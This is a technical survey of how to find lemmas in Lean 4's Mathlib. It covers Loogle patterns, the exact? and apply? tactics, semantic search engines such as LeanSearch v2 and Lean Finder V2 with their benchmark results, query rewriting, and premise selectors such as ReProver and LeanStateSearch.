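An underscore matches any expression. A named hole must match the same expression each time it appears, so `Real.sqrt ?a * Real.sqrt ?a` finds products of a square root with itself. A conclusion filter can include hypotheses in any order, so `⊢ _ < _ → tsum _ < tsum _` finds `tsum_lt_tsum` even though the strict inequality is not the lemma's last hypothesis.

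Commas in a Loogle query combine filters, and a result has to satisfy all of them. Loogle fills named holes separately in each filter, so `?a` can stand for different things on the two sides of a comma. To require the same expression in two places, the user has to put both occurrences in one pattern.

The constants in a pattern do much to narrow Loogle's search. In a README example about `List.replicate`, which builds a list of identical elements, five declarations mention all the constants in the query, and three of them match the pattern. A pattern made only of holes and very common symbols does little to narrow the search.

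### From a vague need to one lemma

Suppose a prover needs the lemma that there are arbitrarily large primes but can't produce its name or its Mathlib statement. The search has to start with a constant, and the obvious guess, `Prime`, is wrong because the lemma uses `Nat.Prime`. Mathlib's `Prime` is the general notion for rings and similar structures. The following queries start from `Nat.Prime`.

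```
Nat.Prime
Nat.Prime, _ ≤ _
Nat.Prime, _ ≤ _, ⊢ ∃ p : ℕ, _
⊢ ∃ p : ℕ, _ ≤ p ∧ Nat.Prime p
```

The first query returns everything that mentions prime numbers, which is too much to read. The second keeps only statements with an inequality, but these include basic facts such as `Nat.Prime.two_le`, which states that every prime is at least 2. Requiring the conclusion to be an existence statement removes that lemma but keeps Bertrand's postulate, whose conclusion is that there is a prime p with n < p and p ≤ 2n. The last query specifies the form of the existence statement and leads to `Nat.exists_infinite_primes`.

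The last step is also the riskiest. The theorem to be proved has `n < p`, but a query with `<` in place of `≤` misses the lemma, as does one with the two conditions in the opposite order. It makes sense to stop at the third query if the list is short enough to read, or to combine a constant with a word, as in `Nat.Prime, "infinite"`. That query also finds `Nat.infinite_setOf_prime`, which states that the set of primes is infinite. The two lemmas have the same mathematical content, but no single pattern closely matches both conclusions.

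### What Loogle cannot match

Loogle can miss a lemma that is more general than the query. A prover working with real numbers might search for b ≤ c → a + b ≤ a + c with the pattern `(_ : ℝ) + _ ≤ _ + _`. Mathlib states this lemma for any suitable ordered structure α, without mentioning ℝ. Loogle can fill the holes in the query but not the variables in the lemma, so the lemma does not match. Leaving the type out of the pattern fixes this but returns more results.

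The number of results depends heavily on the constant. One Loogle result page for `Stonean`, a category of topological spaces that few proofs use, listed 59 declarations, few enough for an agent to read. Searches for common constants need a second filter. In *How to search for theorems in Lean 4*, lakesare describes formal search engines as predictable and comprehensive, provided that the user has a good idea of the statement's shape and is careful with symbols. An empty result therefore shows only that nothing in the indexed version matches the query, not that Mathlib lacks the fact.

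According to an older copy of Loogle's README, the server tries to update to the latest Mathlib every six hours. A local copy of Loogle can instead stay on the project's Mathlib version and also search the project's own modules. The first query is slow because Loogle has to build an index, which it stores and rebuilds whenever the compiled files change.

Users can also call Loogle from inside a proof. According to FormalizedFormalLogic's *LeanSearchClient*, `#loogle` then displays only results that are valid tactics at that point.

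### Letting Lean search with the goal

Lean's search tactics `exact?`, `apply?` and `rw?` use the current goal as their query. The user has to state the right goal but doesn't need to know a name or a constant.

```lean
example (a b c : ℝ) (h : b ≤ c) : a + b ≤ a + c := by
  exact?
```

Lean finds lemmas that may match a goal using a discrimination tree, an index that sorts lemmas by the shape of their conclusions. Lean converts each conclusion into a sequence of symbols, with wildcards in place of the lemma's variables. Leaving aside types and other implicit details, the conclusion `a + b ≤ c + d` becomes "≤, +, wildcard, wildcard, +, wildcard, wildcard". Lean then converts the goal in the same way and follows every branch that has either the same symbol or a wildcard.

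Many lemmas match. For example, transitivity of ≤ has the conclusion x ≤ z, where the wildcards x and z can match the two sums. Lean ranks the matches by how many symbols they share with the goal, not counting wildcards. The wanted lemma shares ≤ and both plus signs, so it ranks above transitivity, which shares only ≤.

The tree is only a first filter, because its wildcards do not record which variables are equal. The lemma for b + a ≤ c + a, for example, has the same sequence of symbols. Lean therefore tries to unify each candidate with the goal by finding values for the lemma's variables that make the two agree. Here it can set the general type α to ℝ, so a lemma more general than the goal can still match. Loogle does the reverse, since only its query has holes.

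After a successful match, the lemma's hypothesis b ≤ c remains as a new goal. Lean passes such goals to `solve_by_elim`, which tries to close them with the available hypotheses, and here `h` closes the goal. The result can be `exact add_le_add_right h a` on v4.28.0 and `exact add_le_add_left h a` on v4.24.0, because Lean uses the lemma statements in the project's own version.

According to Lean's documentation, the search also tries "if and only if" lemmas in both directions and, if the relation is symmetric, looks for the goal with its two sides swapped. By default, it stops when a tenth of the available computing budget is left. If no lemma closes the goal completely, `apply?` is more useful, because it lists lemmas that apply and the goals each would leave.

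### Why new lemmas appear at once

Lean builds the tree the first time someone runs a search in a session, using the modules that the current file imports. To make this fast, it initially records only the first symbol of each conclusion and processes the rest of a branch when a search reaches it. It handles the current file separately and rereads it for every search, so a lemma proved earlier in that file is already available. A new lemma in another file becomes available once the project has compiled that file and the current file imports it.

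Lean 4.28.0 fixed a bug that kept `exact?` from suggesting private declarations in the current file (Lean, 2026). Until 4.33.0, all three tactics waited for the kernel to check earlier theorems in the file, which could make `exact?` appear to hang near the top of long files (Lean, 2026).

A search run inside a file covers only the modules that the file imports, although `grep` can also read the source files of other modules in the project folder. Beginning the file with `import Mathlib` avoids this problem, but if the file imports only a few modules, the search may miss the lemma needed.

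### When the goal is the wrong query

Some lemmas have conclusions so general that they match almost everything. Lean leaves a lemma out of the main tree if its conclusion is just a wildcard or an equation between two wildcards. This can exclude induction principles, because their conclusion is an arbitrary property applied to something. Since version 4.27.0, `exact?` and `apply?` try these lemmas as a fallback. The same release added two options (Lean, 2026). `+all` collects every lemma that works instead of stopping at the first, and `+grind` tries a stronger automated tactic on the remaining goals.

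A more serious limit is that `exact?` looks for a single library lemma that finishes the goal together with the hypotheses. In the cyclotomic exercise, the goal is to prove that 1 + x + … + x^(p−1) is irreducible. Mathlib's irreducibility lemma is stated for the cyclotomic polynomial Φ_p, and the tree does not match that symbol with a sum.

`rw?` suits this case because it searches for equations that can rewrite part of the goal, in either direction. Using `Polynomial.cyclotomic_prime` from right to left turns the sum into Φ_p. `exact?` then has a goal with the same shape as `Polynomial.cyclotomic.irreducible`. But the prover has to pick the useful rewrite from the suggestions, many of which will be valid but unhelpful. If the goal still contains the original quotient (x^p − 1)/(x − 1), the prover must first show that it equals the sum.

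### Suggestions for automated tactics

Current Lean releases also choose lemmas for automated tactics. Lean's developers call this "library suggestions" because few users know the term "premise selection". In version 4.26.0, Lean (2025) added the option `+suggestions` to `grind`, which combines facts and instances of lemmas until it can prove the goal, and to `simp?`, which simplifies the goal by rewriting. Version 4.27.0 added the option to `solve_by_elim`. With `grind +suggestions`, the user doesn't need to name any lemmas. Lean selects some that look relevant and passes them to the tactic, which ignores any it cannot use.

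The default engine combines theorems from the current file with those selected by Sine Qua Non, a method by Hoder and Voronkov that uses symbols and ignores shape. It treats rare symbols as more informative than common ones. A theorem about cyclotomic polynomials may mention addition, but so do thousands of others, so the symbol for cyclotomic polynomials triggers it. The method starts with the symbols in the goal, selects the theorems they trigger, and then repeats this with the symbols in those theorems. A theorem's rarest symbol triggers it, and a tolerance determines how much more common its other symbols can be and still do so.

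Lean's *Sine Qua Non premise selection* describes a variant that ranks theorems by multiplying a factor of 1.5 for each round by the tolerances used. Theorems that take more rounds or looser triggers to reach rank lower. In the cyclotomic exercise, the goal contains no cyclotomic symbol, so `Polynomial.cyclotomic_prime` can appear only in a later round, if at all. The same page notes that the method still needs tuning and evaluation for Lean. Lean's second built-in engine, a simple version of Meng and Paulson's relevance filter, also needs tuning and evaluation.

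The default engine works only in files that import the module `Lean.LibrarySuggestions.Default`, directly or through another module. If no engine is registered, Lean shows an error message recommending that import. Projects can also register a different engine or combine several. For example, the *premise-selection* package on Reservoir documents an engine that sends the goal to a server and combines the response with the built-in suggestions.

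Lean filters deprecated theorems out of the suggestions. The tactic `try?` runs several other tactics and reports what works. The developers stopped it from combining suggestions with `simp_all?` because the combination was very slow in Mathlib and often made the simplifier loop. `try?` can also print a `grind` call that lists the lemmas used, so the finished proof does not have to repeat the selection.

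A method based on rare symbols works well on new material. If a project defines a new concept and proves three lemmas about it, the concept's name appears in very few statements, so the method will select those lemmas for any goal that mentions the concept.

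## Searching by meaning

Semantic search takes a description in ordinary language, so the user doesn't need to know part of a lemma's name or a symbol from its statement. *A Semantic Search Engine for Mathlib4* (Gao, Ju and colleagues, 2024), which describes the first version of LeanSearch, gives Cauchy's mean value theorem as an example. Mathlib calls it `exists_ratio_deriv_eq_ratio_slope`, and searching the documentation for its usual name finds nothing. A semantic engine can find it because the theorem's stored description is similar in meaning to the query. But such an engine usually returns its nearest matches even when Mathlib lacks the result, whereas Loogle returns an empty list.

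### From a query to a ranked list

The standard mode of LeanSearch v2 answers one query at a time. (A separate reasoning mode plans a whole proof and uses the standard mode for its searches.) First, the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B turns the query into a vector. The same model has already computed a vector for each declaration in the index. The engine compares the query's vector q with each stored vector d by cosine similarity:

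```
s(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)
```

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The engine keeps the 50 declarations with the highest similarity, and a reranker puts them in their final order.

The first stage is fast because the embedding model processes queries and declarations separately. Gao and colleagues needed about six hours on one accelerator to embed all of Mathlib, but a search then takes about 0.2 seconds. The disadvantage is that each declaration has a single stored vector, which has to serve every possible query about it.

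The reranker, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, takes the query and one candidate together as input, so it can compare details such as whether their hypotheses agree. The candidate's score is the probability the model assigns to "yes" when prompted to judge whether the candidate is relevant. Running it on hundreds of thousands of declarations for each query would take far too long.

On the MathlibQR benchmark, the embedding model alone has a Recall@10 of 0.657 and an nDCG@10 of 0.494. The full pipeline raises these to 0.780 and 0.623. A small part of the gain comes from giving the models each record's type (theorem, definition or instance), which helps with definitions but makes almost no difference for theorems. Recall@50 also rises, from 0.790 to 0.847. Reordering 50 candidates can't change Recall@50, so the two configurations must also differ in something else, probably the text they embed.

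### Training a model to match queries with lemmas

LeanSearch v2 uses general-purpose models as they are. Lean Finder and its successor, Lean Finder V2, instead train an embedding model on pairs of queries and Mathlib declarations, so that each query ends up closer to its own declaration than to others. The usual method is contrastive training with a loss called InfoNCE. For a batch of B pairs, the loss is

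```
loss = −(1/B) · Σᵢ log [ exp(s(qᵢ, dᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(qᵢ, dⱼ)/τ) ]
```

Here qᵢ is the i-th query, dᵢ is its declaration, and s is cosine similarity. The index j runs over all declarations in the batch. The temperature τ determines how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The fraction is the share of the total that goes to the right declaration, and the loss approaches 0 as this share approaches 1.

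Suppose a batch has three pairs and τ is 0.1, the value in Lean Finder V2. For one query, the right declaration has a similarity of 0.8 and the other two have 0.7 and 0.3. The fraction is exp(8)/(exp(8) + exp(7) + exp(3)), or about 0.73, and this query's loss is 0.32. Almost all of the remainder comes from the declaration at 0.7, so of the two wrong declarations, training mainly lowers that one's similarity. If the right declaration's similarity rises to 0.9 while the others stay the same, the loss falls to 0.13.

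The method needs no labeled wrong answers because it uses the other declarations in the batch as wrong answers. This is risky in Mathlib, where several lemmas can answer the same query. A query about infinitely many primes may be labeled with `Nat.exists_infinite_primes`, but `Nat.infinite_setOf_prime` answers it too. If both are in the batch, the plain loss pushes the second lemma away from the query.

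For Lean Finder V2, Lu and colleagues therefore leave a declaration out of the sum if its similarity to the query is more than 0.1 above the labeled answer's. An alternative answer still counts as wrong unless the model already scores it that far above the labeled one.

### What training means for a new declaration

A new lemma can enter either kind of index without retraining, so the question is how well its vector matches later queries.

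LeanSearch v2 gets its knowledge of Mathlib mainly from the descriptions and the prompts. A new lemma gets its description and vector in the same way as an old one, and search training gives neither an advantage. Gao and colleagues expect this to make the engine easier to maintain and to transfer to libraries written by AI, whose style may differ from Mathlib's.

A trained model could favor the declarations it saw in training. The evaluation of Lean Finder V2 provides some evidence on this, because Lu and colleagues kept every test declaration, and every query for it, out of the training data. On MathlibQR, the model still found the target in its first ten results for 89% of the queries, so it can handle individual declarations it did not train on.

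But those declarations come from established parts of Mathlib, and the training data probably included related lemmas and the same vocabulary. The test does not separately measure the harder case of a new theory that introduces its own definitions. A bottom-up description could help there, because it explains a new definition in terms of older ones. The first Lean Finder learned to match queries directly with formal statements, so a new declaration doesn't need a written description, but the model has to interpret unfamiliar names without one.

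Retraining can teach a model new vocabulary, but the new model's vectors are not comparable with the old model's, so the developers have to embed the whole library again, not just the recent additions.

### LeanExplore's mixed ranking

*LeanExplore* (Asher, 2025) uses an embedding model with 109 million parameters instead of 8 billion and adds two other signals. It also groups declarations from the same block of source code, so a structure and the items Lean generates from it appear as one result.

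Each group has separate vectors for its name, its documentation comment and its description. The description includes words from the file path, such as "field theory". Groups with a similarity below 0.525 drop out, and the rest receive three scores:

- Semantic similarity to the query has a weight of 1.
- BM25+, a keyword score based on the words shared with the query, also has a weight of 1.
- PageRank, which is higher for declarations that many others depend on, has a weight of 0.2.

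Before adding the scores, LeanExplore rescales each one so that the lowest candidate gets 0 and the highest gets 1.

Asher works through the query "finite morphism schemes". The top result states that a finite morphism of schemes is locally of finite type, and the second that it is integral. Without the keyword score, the second result would be `AlgebraicGeometry.Scheme.Hom.toRationalMap`, which turns a morphism into a rational map and has nothing to do with finiteness. Its rescaled similarity is 0.919, compared with 0.884 for the integral lemma. The original similarities of all the candidates lie between 0.599 and 0.653, so the gap before rescaling is only about 0.002. The small model barely distinguishes the two, and the keyword score puts the integral lemma ahead.

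PageRank adds less than 0.01 to the score of any of the top five results. A recently added lemma starts with a low PageRank because little or nothing depends on it yet, but PageRank's small weight limits the disadvantage to 0.2 points out of a possible 2.2.

In Asher's own test, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the engines' results for 300 AI-generated queries. It ranked LeanExplore first in 55.4% of comparisons and the original LeanSearch first in 46.3%, with ties allowed. LeanExplore did worse on very general queries such as "vector space axioms", because no item in the index has such a label.

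### Training on the questions people ask

Machine-written descriptions restate a theorem in full, but people usually ask about a problem they are stuck on. *Lean Finder* (Lu, Emond and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two queries about algebraic elements x and y of a field extension. A typical description states that if x and y have the same minimal polynomial, an isomorphism between the fields they generate sends x to y. A user, however, may have shown that y is a root of the minimal polynomial of x and want to know whether the two minimal polynomials are equal. The two queries use almost the same vocabulary, but they are answered by different lemmas.

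To learn what people ask, the team collected 693 answerable questions from the Lean community's chat and from GitHub. A language model sorted them into five groups by intent:

- finding existing code or lemmas
- writing tactics and other metaprograms
- problems with type classes and instances
- everyday proof writing
- library design and large formalizations

Since 693 questions are far too few to train a model, Lu and colleagues generated more from formal statements that would serve as the answers. They gave GPT-4o each statement and had it choose the intents that fit and write a question for each. This produced 582,102 questions with known answers. Together with descriptions, proof states and formal statements, the training set came to 1.4 million pairs.

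A second training stage used 1,154 triples, each consisting of a query, a preferred result and a rejected one. The triples came from votes on the Lean Finder website and from GPT-4o's judgments. Training on them widened the gap between the two results' similarity to the query. This stage kept the contrastive loss so that the model would not get worse at general search.

Five participants then compared Lean Finder with the first LeanSearch and GPT-4o on 128 queries from GitHub. Lu and colleagues report that users preferred Lean Finder in 81.6% of cases, against 56.9% and 54.1% for the other two. These percentages count every valid ballot that ranked an engine first, second or third, so even last place among the three engines counted. The difference is clearer in first places, of which Lean Finder received 139, GPT-4o 71 and LeanSearch 70, out of about 283 valid ballots with ties allowed.

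### Why short queries are hard

Lean Finder's synthetic questions are still longer than most real ones. In one month of the engine's logs, the median query was 16 tokens for people and 15 for coding agents. The synthetic questions have a median of 34 tokens, and the descriptions used to train search engines have a median of 82.

A short query can leave out the term that Mathlib uses. Of the two queries for `Function.Even.const`, the lemma that a constant function is even, the long one states the condition f(−x) = f(x) and adds that constant functions are even. The short one, "constant function invariant under input negation", omits the word "even". This omission moves the lemma from rank 1 to rank 7 and cuts nDCG@10 from 1 to 0.33.

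### How Lean Finder V2 generates difficult queries

To train on short queries, Lu and colleagues needed many examples with known answers. They used a second language model, the query generator, to write queries that the current search model (the retriever) handles badly. The two models improve in turn:

1. The retriever trains on long, detailed queries.
2. The generator writes eight short queries for each of 2,000 Mathlib statements and receives a reward for each query. Reinforcement learning makes queries like the better-rewarded ones more likely.
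3. The trained generator writes one query for each of about 300,000 declarations, and the retriever trains on these as well as on the detailed queries.
4. The process repeats from step 2 with the improved retriever.

Two such rounds produced Lean Finder V2. In the first, the generator also learned to imitate 2,000 real queries from people and agents, so that its own queries would have a realistic style.

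The reward depends on the rank k that the current retriever gives to the right declaration:

```
reward = max(0, j · f(k) − 0.15 · p)

f(k) = 0                       if k ≤ 5 or k > 100
f(k) = log(k/5) / log(30/5)    if 5 < k ≤ 30
f(k) = 1                       if 30 < k ≤ 100
```

The factor j is 1 if another language model judges that the declaration answers the query, and 0 otherwise. The length penalty p is 0 up to 40 tokens and rises to 1 at 50 tokens. When j is 1 and p is 0, the reward is 0.19 if the query's target is at rank 7, 0.61 at rank 15 and the maximum of 1 at rank 50.

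The thresholds at 5 and 30 come from usage logs. Almost every search returns at least five results, so a target in the first five counts as found. Hardly any search returns more than 30, so pushing the target below rank 30 earns nothing extra. When the target ranks below 100, the query usually lacks something needed to identify the declaration. Lu and colleagues did not test other thresholds, because each would require retraining both models.

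Because j multiplies the difficulty term, the generator cannot earn a reward by writing a query about something else. The full reward worked best in an experiment with one round of training. Before the retriever saw any generated queries, its nDCG@10 on MathlibQR was 0.611. A reward for difficulty alone lowered that score to 0.602, while a reward for faithfulness alone raised it to 0.623 and the full reward raised it to 0.682.

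Updating the generator also improved retrieval. When Lu and colleagues drew a second set of queries from the first-round generator, Recall@10 fell from 0.842 to 0.830. When they trained the generator against the improved retriever before drawing the queries, it rose to 0.893 instead.

### What MathlibQR tests

The queries for MathlibQR's 200 declarations come in six styles. Urysohn's lemma, `exists_continuous_zero_one_of_isClosed` in Mathlib, has all six:

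| Style | Query for Urysohn's lemma | Queries in this style |
|---|---|---|
| Lean | The statement in a mixture of Lean terms and English | 199 |
| LaTeX | The statement as a formula | 200 |
| Plain English | A full sentence about disjoint closed sets in a normal space | 199 |
| Slogan | A shorter version of that sentence | 197 |
| Nickname | "Urysohn's lemma" | 128 |
| Special case | A continuous ramp separates [0, 1] from [2, 3] in ℝ | 23 |

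With a median length of 14 tokens, the 810 shared queries are about as short as those in Lean Finder's logs.

Lu and colleagues also ran the engines on 2,526 detailed queries from the first Lean Finder's test data. The table shows both sets of results.

| Engine | Short queries: nDCG@10 | Short queries: Recall@10 | Detailed queries: nDCG@10 | Detailed queries: Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanExplore | 0.393 | 0.569 | 0.406 | 0.661 |
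| Lean Finder | 0.533 | 0.698 | 0.742 | 0.914 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5 | 0.641 | 0.747 | 0.363 | 0.485 |
| LeanSearch v2 with reranking | 0.623 | 0.780 | 0.691 | 0.873 |
| Lean Finder V2 | 0.732 | 0.893 | 0.749 | 0.919 |

Lean Finder V2 leads by a wide margin on short queries, even without a reranker. It starts from the same embedding model as LeanSearch v2, so the gain does not come from a larger model. On detailed queries, it only slightly outperforms the first Lean Finder, which suggests that the new training mainly solved the problem of missing context.

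Smaller differences between MathlibQR scores are weaker evidence that one tool is better than another. *TheoremGraph* (Kurgan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.746 to 0.802 for a configuration with a Recall@10 of 0.775. The gap between LeanSearch v2 and Claude Code is about as large as the uncertainty in either score.

LeanSearch v2 does particularly well when the query is a special case of a more general statement in Mathlib. In a small sample of 23 such queries, LeanSearch v2 with reranking found 18 of the targets in its first ten results, compared with 8 for Lean Finder and 5 for LeanExplore. This kind of query matters because a prover is usually working on a specific case and doesn't have the general statement.

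With reranking, LeanSearch v2 is much better at finding theorems, definitions and instances than other kinds of declarations, such as classes and structures. Its Recall@10 is above 0.91 for the first group, which makes up 493 of the 810 queries. Its overall score is 0.780, so it can have found only about 176 of the remaining 317 targets. LeanExplore, by far the weakest engine overall, found about 182 of these, perhaps because it uses names and keywords.

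### What text to embed

Kurgan and colleagues studied this problem using the same untrained embedding model as LeanSearch v2. They first embedded only a one-line description of each declaration, which gave a Recall@10 of 0.586 on the 810 queries. Retrieval was poor for classes and structures. Some of them, such as `Lattice`, are little more than a name for a familiar concept, so a short description gives the model little to match. When the target was a structure, it appeared in the first ten results for only 12.9% of Lean-style queries.

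They then added a second vector for the name, type signature and dependencies. They also matched queries directly with declaration names, rewrote the queries, and kept more candidates from the fast first pass. These changes raised Recall@10 to 0.767. Finally, they added the declarations that each result depends on, so a search that finds a fact about lattices can also return `Lattice` itself. This brought Recall@10 to 0.775, nearly the same as LeanSearch v2 with its reranker. But LeanSearch v2 still ranked the right result higher, with nDCG@10 of 0.623 against 0.548.

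The gains came mostly from classes, structures and definitions, while results for theorems and instances got slightly worse. A prover that mainly needs lemmas would therefore see less benefit than the average improvement across all types.

### Why Claude Code falls behind on detailed queries

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked without a semantic search engine in this comparison. It could read Mathlib's documentation and source files online, and it had to return exactly ten names for each query. With Sonnet 5 as its model, it beat the first Lean Finder on short queries. Its Recall@10 fell to 0.485 on detailed queries, whereas every semantic engine in the table scored higher on detailed queries than on short ones.

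Lu and colleagues attribute the reversal to what each test requires. A short query may require guessing the Mathlib term for a familiar idea. Sonnet 5 can produce many of Mathlib's names from memory, and it can look through the documentation and try again. A detailed query instead requires choosing one declaration from many nearly identical ones, which the trained engines learned to do from hundreds of thousands of pairs.

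This is plausible, but two features of the tests probably widen the gap. MathlibQR includes nicknames such as "Hall's marriage theorem", which suit a model that has memorized theorem names. The detailed queries come from the same project as much of Lean Finder's training data, so their style favors both Lean Finder engines. But their style does not favor LeanSearch v2, and its score of 0.873 is also far above Claude Code's.

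On real queries, Claude Code did worse than its MathlibQR score suggests. Lu and colleagues took 200 queries by people and agents from engine logs and had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 rank five systems with the systems' names hidden. Claude Code had the worst average rank with both judges. Lean Finder V2 had the best, but its lead was modest. The judges ranked it first for 35% and 38% of the queries, and LeanSearch v2 first for 26% and 32%.

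Claude Code's result on short queries also provides little evidence about new lemmas, because the agent has to look up their names instead of recalling them.

### When rewriting a query helps

A language model can also rewrite a short query before the search. The first LeanSearch used GPT-4 to expand the query into a formal statement and a full informal one, matching the format of the index records. Gao and colleagues found that this significantly improved searches by theorem name. A bare name like "Modus Tollens" has little in common with a record that spells out the statement, and the expansion supplies the missing statement.

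The same kind of rewriting makes Lean Finder V2's results worse. Lu and colleagues tried four rewriting methods on the 810 MathlibQR queries. Two came from LeanSearch and LeanDex, the third used a one-line prompt, and the fourth used a prompt that an optimizer had developed from the one-line version. The last column shows one example, a query about adjoint functors.

| Rewriting | nDCG@1 | Recall@10 | Rank of the target in the example |
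|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.558 | 0.893 | 7 |
| LeanSearch | 0.475 | 0.808 | 8 |
| LeanDex | 0.520 | 0.852 | 16 |
| One-line prompt | 0.532 | 0.854 | 7 |
| Optimized prompt | 0.588 | 0.895 | 1 |

In the example, the query gives the equation Φ(F.map f ≫ g) = f ≫ Φ(g) for adjoint functors F and G, but does not explain Φ. The target is `CategoryTheory.Adjunction.homEquiv_naturality_left`. The optimized prompt's version keeps the equation and identifies Φ as `Adjunction.homEquiv` and the property as left naturality. LeanSearch's version replaces the equation with a long paraphrase and wrongly calls it a triangle identity, which is a different fact about adjunctions. LeanDex's version adds general remarks about category theory without identifying Φ.

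The optimizer, GEPA, developed its prompt by trial and error on 200 generated queries with known answers. It scored each rewritten query by the target's rank, and by comparing that rank with those from the original query and the one-line prompt's rewrite. A language model then reviewed the successes and failures and revised the prompt. The final prompt leaves clear queries almost unchanged and, for others, favors one short clarification over several paraphrases.

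These results show that rewriting can remove information that a well-trained retriever would have used. LeanSearch's rewriting may not be harmful in LeanSearch itself, since its developers designed it for a different model and index. Even the optimized prompt hardly changes Recall@10. It mostly raises the rank of a target that the engine had already found, which helps an agent that reads only the first result or two.

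A good rewrite also depends on what the rewriting model learned about Mathlib in training. In the adjunction example, the model had to supply the name `Adjunction.homEquiv`. If the relevant definition is newer than the model's training data, it can't supply the term and may add an outdated one. A safer method is to search with both the original query and the rewrite, then combine the two rankings, as Kurgan and colleagues do. Their rewriting model drafts a statement that might answer the query, and the original query still contributes to the ranking if the draft is wrong. They tested this only together with other changes, so its separate effect is unknown.

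These methods all improve the match between a query and a single declaration. When Kurgan and colleagues applied their settings to theorems whose proofs need several lemmas, the share of needed lemma groups found in the first ten results fell from 0.224 to 0.165. As in the cyclotomic exercise, those lemmas may share no words with the theorem, so matching its wording more closely can rank them lower.

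## Predicting which lemmas a proof will need

Lean's `exact?` searches from the current proof state but finds only lemmas whose conclusions match the goal. Premise selection starts from the same state and uses a model trained on existing proofs to predict which declarations will be useful. It can suggest a lemma that rewrites part of the goal, or one that only prepares for a later step.

Most premise selectors predict the lemmas needed at one point in a proof at a time. The reasoning mode of LeanSearch v2 instead plans a whole proof and then looks for the lemmas the plan requires.

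### ReProver: a search before every tactic

The first language-model provers wrote each tactic from the proof state alone. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) explains that such a model has to memorize which lemma names go with which goals, so it does badly on theorems that need lemmas that weren't in its training data. The paper's prover, ReProver, searches the library before each tactic and uses the results to write it.

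One of their examples shows why it helps to search again at each step. The theorem is that the greatest common divisor of n and n is n, and the library defines the gcd by Euclid's algorithm. The proof deals with n = 0 separately and then unfolds the definition, which leaves this goal:

```
gcd ((n + 1) % (n + 1)) (n + 1) = n + 1
```

The sign `%` means the remainder after division. The lemma `mod_self`, which states that n % n = 0, turns the left side into `gcd 0 (n + 1)`, and `gcd_zero_left` finishes the proof. The original theorem doesn't mention remainders, so `mod_self` looks relevant only after the proof unfolds the definition.

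ReProver handles each proof state as follows:

1. An encoder turns the state into a vector. The same encoder has already computed a vector for every premise.
2. ReProver takes the 100 premises whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the state's.
3. It joins their text to the text of the state and cuts the result to a fixed length.
4. A second model reads this text and writes several candidate tactics.
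5. Lean runs the candidates, and a search algorithm picks the most promising resulting state to continue from.

The input to the model that writes the tactics also included retrieved premises during training, so the model could learn when to use one and when to rely on a name it had memorized. The cut in step 3 may remove some of the 100 premises before they reach the model.

Yang and colleagues trained the encoder on human proofs, pairing each proof state with the premises that the next tactic used. Early versions often returned the wrong premise from the right file, an easy mistake because Mathlib files contain families of similar lemmas. They therefore added incorrect premises from the same file as the correct one to the contrastive training. This raised Recall@10 from 33.1% to 38.4%, compared with 17.2% for a plain keyword search.

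The 38.4% score may understate how well the tool finds useful lemmas, because the test counts a premise as correct only if it appears in the tactic that a person wrote next. Many proof states allow several good tactics, and lemmas used only in the other tactics earn no credit. Recall@10 was lower, at 27.6%, on a harder test in which every proof uses at least one premise that no training proof used.

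### Which premises a file can use

ReProver ranks only accessible premises, which are those the current theorem could use because they are declared earlier in the same file or in the files it imports. For example, a proof of `gcd_zero_left` can't use the theorem about gcd(n, n), because that theorem comes later in the file.

The data for ReProver contained 130,262 premises, of which an average theorem could access 33,160. Restricting the search to accessible premises raised Recall@10 from 36.2% to 38.4% for ReProver and from 11.9% to 17.2% for keyword search. Keyword search gained more, presumably because it had been returning more inaccessible premises.

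The average comes from Mathlib's own files, each of which imports only part of the library. In a file that begins with `import Mathlib`, nearly everything is accessible, so the restriction removes very little. In a file with few imports, it can exclude the best lemma, as can also happen with `exact?`.

### LeanStateSearch: hypotheses and conclusion apart

People can run this kind of search on the LeanStateSearch website. Tao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe its model in *Assisting Mathematical Formalization with A Learning-based Premise Retriever*. They trained it from scratch on Lean text, using a tokenizer (which splits text into units for the model) made for Lean. The model has 67 million parameters, less than a third as many as ReProver's encoder.

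The model computes one vector for a lemma's hypotheses and another for its conclusion. The similarity between a proof state s and a lemma p is the average of two cosines:

```
sim(s, p) = ½ · [ cos(s, hypotheses of p) + cos(s, conclusion of p) ]
```

A lemma can score well because the proof state supplies its assumptions or because its conclusion resembles the goal. The model's input does not include the lemma's name, so renaming a lemma does not change its vector.

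Training on Lean text before learning to match states with lemmas helped most, raising Recall@10 from 30.3% to 37.7%. The separate vectors for hypotheses and conclusions added only about one percentage point. Tao and colleagues also trained a reranker. They tested the model with and without the reranker against a ReProver encoder they retrained on the same data.

| Model | Recall@1 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
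| ReProver | 11.8% | 36.7% |
| LeanStateSearch without reranker | 5.9% | 37.7% |
| LeanStateSearch with reranker | 15.2% | 46.5% |

The published scores that beat ReProver by a wide margin include the reranker. Tao told users that the public site launched without it to save computing costs, so the middle row better reflects the results they got. Without the reranker, the tool found about as many premises as ReProver in the first ten results but ranked a correct one first only half as often.

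Van Doorn tried the site on a small lemma from a formalization project, which states that if f ≤ g almost everywhere, then the average of f is at most the average of g. For the initial proof state, the second result was a useful lemma that expands an average into an integral divided by a measure. After that expansion he needed `ENNReal.div_le_div_right`, which compares two fractions with the same denominator, but it was only the 30th result. Many of the lemmas above it looked like the goal but didn't apply. After he removed the denominators, the first result was the lemma that finishes the proof.

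The 30th place shows a weakness of comparing vectors, since a lemma can be similar to a state without fitting it. `apply?` instead tests each candidate against the goal and discards those that fail. An agent can get some of the same benefit by trying each suggestion in Lean, if it reads far enough down the list.

### LeanPremise: everything needed to finish the goal

A person reading suggestions needs one good lemma near the top, whereas an automated prover can work through dozens of candidates but usually fails if a necessary one is missing. Zhu, Clune and colleagues (2025) designed the selector LeanPremise, described in *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer*, for automated provers. A hammer selects lemmas for a goal, passes them to an automated theorem prover outside the proof assistant, and turns any proof the prover finds into one that the proof assistant can check.

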